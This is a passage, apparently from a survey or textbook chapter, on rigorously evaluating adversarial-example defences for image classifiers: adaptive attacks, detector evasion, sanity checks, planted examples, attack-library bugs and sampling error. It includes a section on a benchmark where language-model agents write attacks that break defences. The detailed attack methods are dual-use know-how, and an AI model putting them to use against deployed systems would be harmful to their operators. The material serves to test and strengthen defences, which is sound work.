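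AutoAttack has a version for randomised defences. It averages 20 gradients per step and evaluates each of Square's changes by its average effect over 20 runs. It leaves out FAB, because FAB's examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them. In all nine tests of randomised models, this version found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than ten points in seven of them. For one defence, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. But a fixed number of draws cannot suit every defence, and PGD with EOT reduced the accuracy of DiffPure, a purification defence, much further than AutoAttack did.

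Detectors are a different problem because the altered image must both fool the classifier and look normal to the detector. AutoAttack is designed only to fool the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues examined a detector called *The Odds are Odd*, which adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the model's logits change too much. PGD keeps raising the loss, so it produces images that the model misclassifies with unusual confidence. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change, so it produces images that noise easily pushes back across the decision boundary. The detector could recognise both kinds.

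Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image x* of another class and tried to reproduce its logits, minimising

‖Z(x′) − Z(x*)‖₂².

An image with the same logits as a normal one has a normal level of confidence. The designers had claimed that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at 8/255. Depending on the version, it caught 17% or 10% of the new examples, all of which fooled the classifier. When the attack also averaged this loss over the random noise, the detector caught none.

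Some defences run a separate calculation on each input, which makes a general attack computationally intensive and unreliable. Another detector in the same study counted the gradient steps needed to make the model misclassify an image. It rejected images that took too many steps, as well as images whose predictions changed under noise. A gradient attack on this detector would have to differentiate through the step-counting procedure, which is itself an attack. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by making a high-confidence adversarial example and mixing it with the original image. Mixtures with too much of the adversarial image failed the step test, and those with too little failed the noise test, so they used binary search to find one that passed both. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with no detections.

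They argue that such gaps are unavoidable because, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Adding more attacks would close known gaps, but a new defence could create another.

### Thirteen defences that had tried adaptive tests

The two detectors were among 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues selected from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading conferences. By 2020, most designers had accepted that they should attack their own defences using knowledge of how they worked, and nearly all of the 13 papers included such a test. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13. The designers of 12 replied and confirmed the results.

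The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what kind of attack they needed to test their own.

The error-correcting codes defence gives each class a code, a string of ones and zeros, and trains a separate network to predict each digit. It then chooses the class whose code is closest to the networks' combined output. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

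With a much larger budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, yet the reported accuracy was still nearly 40%. This made Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the gradient was faulty, and they found the cause in the code. Each network's output went through a sigmoid, which squeezes it between 0 and 1, then a logarithm, a softmax and the second logarithm that cross-entropy requires. Rounding errors in these steps spoiled the gradient.

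The attackers removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm from the version of the model they attacked and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and counted a success if any step produced an adversarial example, instead of checking only the last step. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

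**Asymmetrical adversarial training** was much harder to fault, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. It trains one detector per class to recognise genuine images of that class and give low scores to altered images of other classes. An ordinary classifier chooses a label, and the system rejects the image if the detector for that label gives it a low score.

The designers had written an adaptive attack with two stages. It first fooled the classifier and then maximised

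maxᵢ≠y hᵢ(x′),

the highest score that any wrong class's detector gave the image. But only one detector matters. If the classifier now labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, the attacker needs a high score from the cat detector. The original loss could spend the budget on raising the horse detector's score, which would not get the image accepted.

Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target label t at the start, so that both stages worked towards the same class:

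L = Z_t − maxᵢ≠t Zᵢ until this margin reaches a small constant κ, and h_t(x′) from then on.

The attack ran 100 steps for every possible target and kept the best result. With perturbations of up to 8/255 and thresholds that rejected 5% of genuine images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

A second version of the defence had no separate classifier and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. The designers' loss for this version had a similar fault, because raising every detector's score by the same amount increases the loss but doesn't change the answer. Maximising the gap between the target's score and the highest other score reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training. Doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered it by only about one more point, so the loss had been the main problem.

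From these cases, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool can replace them. AutoAttack had covered four of the same defences, but it only partly succeeded against two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely.

### The same problem since 2020

Better guidance has not ended overstated results. Diallo and Patras published Sabre, which filters noise from an image and reconstructs it, at a leading security conference in 2024. Carlini (2024) reported in *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses* that correcting one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defence. All the gradient attacks in a suite run through the defence's code, so a bug there can weaken every one of them, and someone has to read the code to find it. A 2025 study found that the original tests of twelve defences for language models had overstated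 their robustness in the same way.

### Can language models design the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues' argument against automation is strongest for attacks fixed in advance. It applies less clearly to an automated agent that reads a defence's code and writes an attack to suit it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this on their own.

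They started with about 612,000 papers and used automatic filters to reduce them to 1,652 that might describe a defence. They then chose by hand 211 that were clearly defences, differed from one another and came with code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours' work, usually because it relied on outdated software. The final set contains 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which are published methods rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

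For each defence, the agent receives the code, a working way to run the model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It may also receive the paper. It must return an altered version of each image that stays within the budget. The benchmark scores the attack automatically by running the defended model on the altered images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

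General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues then built an agent that works through four tasks in order: running the defence on an image, making it differentiable, attacking it with FGSM and extending FGSM to an iterative attack. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations each model completed each task for.

| Stage completed | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
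|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the defence | 12 | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| Makes it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM works | 6 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Iterative attack works | 5 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best but failed to run 20 of the defences. Old software caused much of the difficulty. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version did not have.

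Other failures were in the attack. In nine cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the defence differentiable but could not get FGSM to work, because the gradient did not point towards adversarial examples. In one of these, it had replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that was the sum of the pixels. When a defence masked its gradients, the model never correctly identified a remedy. Giving the model the published paper showing how to break the defence did not help much either.

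The tidy versions were far easier to break. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real implementations, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% and 21%. A test made up of tidy versions would therefore have ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher, even though it did worse on real code.

The score has two limits as a measure of skill. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because some defences are robust by this standard. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, for example, keeps just over half of its ordinary accuracy under AutoAttack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that breaking a defence in the benchmark doesn't conclusively refute the published version, since some of the benchmark's implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned.

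Results improved within months. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the tidy defences and 30% of the real ones. Several agents combined broke 87% and 37%. Opus 4 was only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the tidy defences but more than twice as successful on the real ones.

These figures describe models from the first half of 2025 and probably understate what current ones can do. Agents built on newer models have since devised algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models. Although this task differs from breaking an unfamiliar image defence, it requires the agent to invent, test and improve an attack without human help.

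## How can an evaluator tell that an attack was strong enough?

When an attack fails on most images, the model may be robust or the attack may be too weak. Evaluators can check the attack's strength by running it in situations where they already know what a good attack would achieve.

### Checks with a known answer

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the classifier's accuracy under attack against the perturbation budget, and extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should succeed on every image, because the attacker could replace the photograph with a picture of something else. An L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same plain grey, so the classifier would give them all the same label and be right on only 10% of CIFAR-10 images. The curve should never rise, since a larger budget allows every image that a smaller one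 does. If it rises, or levels off above zero, the attack has a fault.

In the white-box setting, an iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, because it can reach every image that a single step can and it recomputes the gradient after each step. If FGSM beats PGD, the step size may be wrong or the gradients may be useless. Plotting the loss after each step for a single image helps find the cause, because the loss should mostly rise. The comparison between FGSM and PGD doesn't apply to transfer attacks, where extra steps often weaken the attack.

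Adding steps or restarts should eventually stop changing the result. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. At 8/255, they expect white-box attacks to settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. They also point out that few real attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low step limit is hard to justify as realistic. They report that using at least ten random starting points works well.

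Li and colleagues' attack on DiffPure passed this check for both steps and random draws. The protocol in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* has a similar check that continues a 60-step attack to 180 steps.

A stable result means only that the search has converged for the loss it used. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations used a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimiser could have missed adversarial examples. Evaluators therefore also need to try other losses, for example by targeting each wrong class in turn.

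Random noise is another comparison, because an attack that follows gradients should do far more damage than noise of the same size. In *Keep It Real*, an attack on a diffusion purifier using gradients from a trained stand-in did about as much damage as random noise, so those gradients carried no useful information. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. If any of them fools the model where the main attack failed, the main attack was not strong enough.

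They also warn against using their list to decide whether a defence passes. An ineffective defence could satisfy every item, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy all of them.

### Six indicators of a failing attack

Some faults show up in the attack's own records. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six signs of such faults that software can check, and gives a fix for each.

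| Indicator | What the software looks for | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average gradients, as in EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
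| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The example fools the surrogate but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no budget | Change the loss |

An attack can find an image that fools the model, then keep iterating and return a later one that does not. This programming fault, called silent success, was widespread. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most popular Python attack libraries, all of which returned the last image instead of the best one. In the original test of k-winners-take-all, it affected 23 of 100 images.

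Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven published defences, using 100 images for each, and then made the suggested repairs. They already knew that the original tests of six of these defences were wrong. They added the seventh, a detector called deep neural rejection, to show that the indicators also work on detectors.

| Defence | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack | Indicators triggered by the original |
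|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
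| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Transfer failure |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

PGD worked properly on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and it triggered no indicators on either. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all triggered two, which suggests that 9% was still too high. These results show that the indicators can detect known faults, but a new defence could fail in a way that none of the six covers.

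The indicators can also give warnings that are hard to interpret. When Pintor and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks on six more recent models, the unconstrained attack failed on all ten test images for one model and on two to five of the ten for the others. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. This conclusion may be too strong, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search effectively within 8/255 of it. The warning justifies trying another loss, but it doesn't show how much the reported accuracy would fall.

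### Planting adversarial examples

A more direct test is to hide adversarial examples in the model and see whether the attack finds them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this separately for each test image:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the image well inside the budget, and at least one copy at its edge.
2. Run all the copies through the defended model and record the output of its second-to-last layer.
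3. Train a new last layer that gives the original and the inner copies one label and the edge copies another. If it cannot separate the two groups perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on this modified model.

Every edge copy is now an adversarial example within the budget, so a good attack should succeed on nearly every image. The modified model keeps all of the defence except its last layer, including anything that masks its gradients. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer's logits to match the range of the old layer's, because very large or small logits can make a weak attack fail.

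The pass mark was success on 95% of the images, and the original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences fell short of it. Other researchers had already broken most of these defences, but two were still unbroken.

One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack found a planted example on only 4% of the images. A bug let some of the network's internal averages keep changing during the attack, so the network changed while the attack was trying to fool it. Fixing the bug and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 let the attack find the planted example on 100% of the images and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

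The other defence was a detector, for which Zimmermann and colleagues used two tests. In the first, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the second, the inverted version, one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 26% and 63%. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

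The test missed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack itself worked, but the evaluators had set it to move away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this, because the modified model always starts with the right answer. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images.

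A pass is therefore informative only if random search does much worse than the attack. Evaluators can make the test harder by moving the boundary between the two labels closer to the planted examples. On one defence, Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks that left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. The two weaker attacks scored lower as the test became harder, while the strongest still found a planted example every time. Because a test can become so hard that even a good attack fails it, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a hard test and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack with random search.

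An attack with a failing score can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks in the study also scored below 95%, although all four greatly reduced the accuracy of the defences they targeted. Stronger attacks on those defences may still exist.

### The same attack in different code

An evaluator who downloads a well-known attack also has to check its code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, mostly with default settings. Each implementation was limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps.

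One measure of an attack's strength, called optimality, is based on how close the attack comes to the smallest changes that any of the tested attacks found. An attack has an optimality of 100% if it matches the smallest known change on every image.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 1, 2, 3 and 4 brightness levels. If an attack needs changes of 2, 2, 4 and 4 levels on the same images, its average is 3, compared with 2.5 for the smallest known changes. The largest of those known changes is 4, so the attack's optimality is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 67%. At a budget of 4/255, the attack fools the model on all four images, as the best attacks do, so its weakness appears only at smaller budgets.

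For L1 budgets, which limit the sum of all the changes, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART used five random starts by default and the original used one, so ART's version used up its allowed computation on restarts before it could try smaller changes. Restarts usually make an attack stronger, but when computation is capped, they leave less of it for the rest of the attack.

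The default loss may matter even more. On ImageNet with an L∞ budget, APGD scored 97% in one library, which used the difference-of-logits-ratio loss by default, and 39.1% in the original code, which used cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues don't isolate the loss as the cause. The original code scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10, so its result on one dataset was a poor guide to its result on the other.

An attack should always succeed when there is no limit on how much it can change an image. With no limit on the L∞ change, however, one library's version of an attack called BB fooled CIFAR-10 models on only 42.9% of images. Other implementations crashed under certain conditions. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues urge practitioners to inspect attack code before relying on it, especially where regulation requires robustness tests.

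No attack reached 100% optimality, which supports running several different attacks and combining their results. The ranking is less useful for choosing settings, because an evaluator can usually run more than 2,000 passes. An attack that ranks low because it uses many restarts may do much better with more passes.

### How many images are enough?

Even a perfect attack gives an uncertain result when the evaluator runs it on a small sample. If the true accuracy under an attack is p and the sample has n images, the 95% interval is roughly

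p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n ).

With 100 images and a measured accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving its width takes four times as many images.

| Test images | 95% interval at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60 | ±12.7 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 512 | ±4.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

The confidence interval formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If an attack fools the model on all 100 images, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but the true accuracy could still be about 3%. Checking a small sample can also miss common faults. A fault that appears in none of ten images could still affect about a quarter of the test set.

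This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of images. It describes accuracy under the attack the evaluator ran, and a stronger attack could push accuracy far below it.

Comparisons between defences are more precise when both are tested on the same images. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, accuracy was 75.0% for the purifier with a fixed noise level (interval 63.3% to 85.0%) and 56.7% for SSNI (43.3% to 68.3%). These intervals overlap, but both purifiers were tested on the same 60 pages, and the interval for the difference between them ran from 8.3 to 30.0 points. That interval excludes zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

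A randomised defence adds a second source of error, because its answers vary between runs on the same image. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* reports three trials of an attack on a diffusion purifier, all on the same 60 images. With one run of the purifier per altered image, accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%. With 50 runs combined per image, it was 55%, 57% and 58%. More runs reduced the variation between trials, but not the error from using only 60 images.

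### What a certificate adds

A certificate, or proof that an image is safe, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which an attack cannot do. Suppose an attack fools the model on 40 of 100 images and a solver proves that another 45 are safe. Robust accuracy on the 100 images is then between 45% and 60%, and the evaluator knows which 15 remain undecided.

Those 15 images are the ones to try a stronger attack or a longer proof on. If the attack succeeds on a certified image, the attack, the proof or the code has a bug. A narrow gap shows that the attack was nearly as strong as possible, but a wide gap may be due to a weak attack or a weak proof.

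The two figures must refer to the same images, budget and system. Randomised smoothing, for example, gives its guarantees in the L2 norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, a guarantee for changes of L2 length 0.5 covers an L∞ budget of only about 2.3/255, because changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an L2 length of 0.5. The guarantee also applies to a vote over many noisy copies of the image, so it does not cover a system that runs its denoiser once. Li and colleagues consider the sampling needed for this vote a serious obstacle to using smoothing in practice.

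Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where both are possible, but they note that a proof covers only the images the evaluator checked. Accuracy on new images is still an estimate with sampling error.

### A protocol for a randomised denoiser

Suppose a defence adds random noise to a CIFAR-10 image, removes the noise with a denoiser and passes the result to a classifier. It does this once per request, and its designers claim it resists L∞ changes of up to 8/255.

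In this threat model, the attacker knows the classifier, the denoiser and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise values the system will draw. The evaluator picks 1,000 test images at random before running any attack and measures accuracy on the unaltered images over 50 runs each.

The threat model should also state how the system combines its runs. For one diffusion purifier in the MEFA study, combining 50 runs instead of using one raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.55% to 90.79% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.56% to 35.48%. Because this system uses one run per request, the evaluator should score each image by the share of single runs that are correct.

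The attack computes the gradient through the classifier and every denoising step, using checkpointing if memory is limited. The evaluator checks this gradient against the one from ordinary backpropagation on a shorter version of the denoiser. In the MEFA study, the two agreed to within about one part in a million.

Attacks that use approximate gradients can make a weak defence look much stronger than it is. The MEFA study tested a purifier that cleans each image in 1,500 small random steps, guided by a network that scores how typical the image looks. The defence's accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA, which approximates the gradient, and 6.08% when the attack used the full gradient.

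A reasonable starting point is PGD with 200 steps, 20 random draws per step and five random starts, run once with cross-entropy and once with the margin loss. This requires 20,000 gradients per image for each loss. Such attacks can be slow. In *Keep It Real*, a successful attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 GPUs. To save time, the evaluator can tune the attack on 100 of the images before running it on all 1,000.

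| Check on the 100 images | Expected result | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the random draws fixed | The attack succeeds more often | Wrong gradient or loss |
| Raise the budget to 128/255 | Accuracy falls to 10% or less | Unsuitable loss or step size |
| Replace the attack with random noise | Accuracy is much higher | Useless gradients |
| Double the draws, steps or restarts, one at a time | Accuracy hardly changes | The attack stopped too early |
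| Plant adversarial examples | The attack finds them on at least 95% of the images, and random search on far fewer | Any of these faults |

The denoiser's output changes from run to run, so the planted test needs adjusting. The simplest way is to hold the random draws fixed while training the new last layer and attacking it. This tests the gradient and the loss, but not whether 20 draws are enough.

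The evaluator computes transfer examples on the classifier alone, the classifier with a different denoiser, and an ensemble that includes adversarially trained models. Momentum and random image transformations make these examples stronger. For query attacks, the evaluator can use Square Attack and SPSA, averaging the scores over several runs.

Without that averaging, a query attack may reveal very little. Li and colleagues tested their purifier, ADBM, on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Accuracy was 93.49% on the unaltered images and 93.16% to 93.49% under three query attacks, which reduced an undefended model's accuracy to between 9% and 17%. They present this as a practical advantage, and it may be one against attackers of that kind. But the randomness alone could also have made these attacks fail, so the white-box result is more reliable evidence of the defence's strength.

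**Worst case for each image.** The final score uses the most damaging altered version of each image:

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ q(i, a).

N is the number of images, and q(i, a) is the share of runs in which the system correctly labels the version of image i made by attack a. The unaltered image also counts as a version. Suppose the system labels two images correctly in 90% and 20% of runs under one attack, and in 30% and 80% under another. Each attack alone gives an accuracy of 55%, but taking the lower share for each image gives 25%.

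The evaluator should use one set of random draws to choose the version of an image that fools the system most often, then score that version on fresh draws. Suppose five versions of an image each fool the system on 20% of runs. If the evaluator tries each version ten times, there is a 47% chance that at least one appears to succeed on 40% of runs or more. The MEFA study found a similar problem in DiffAttack, which counted an image as broken the first time the defence failed. The DiffAttack paper reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure, but the MEFA study measured 61.57% after running DiffAttack and retesting each resulting image on 50 fresh runs.

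The evaluator should publish the code, the trained models and a single command that runs the whole defence on an image, so that other researchers don't have to rebuild it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences than attacking them. The evaluator should also publish the altered images, the result for each image under each attack, every setting, and the plots of accuracy against budget and number of steps. The headline result should include the attack and the uncertainty, for example "at most 43% robust accuracy at 8/255 (95% interval 40% to 46%, 1,000 images), under PGD with 200 steps, 20 draws and five starts, combined with transfer and query attacks".
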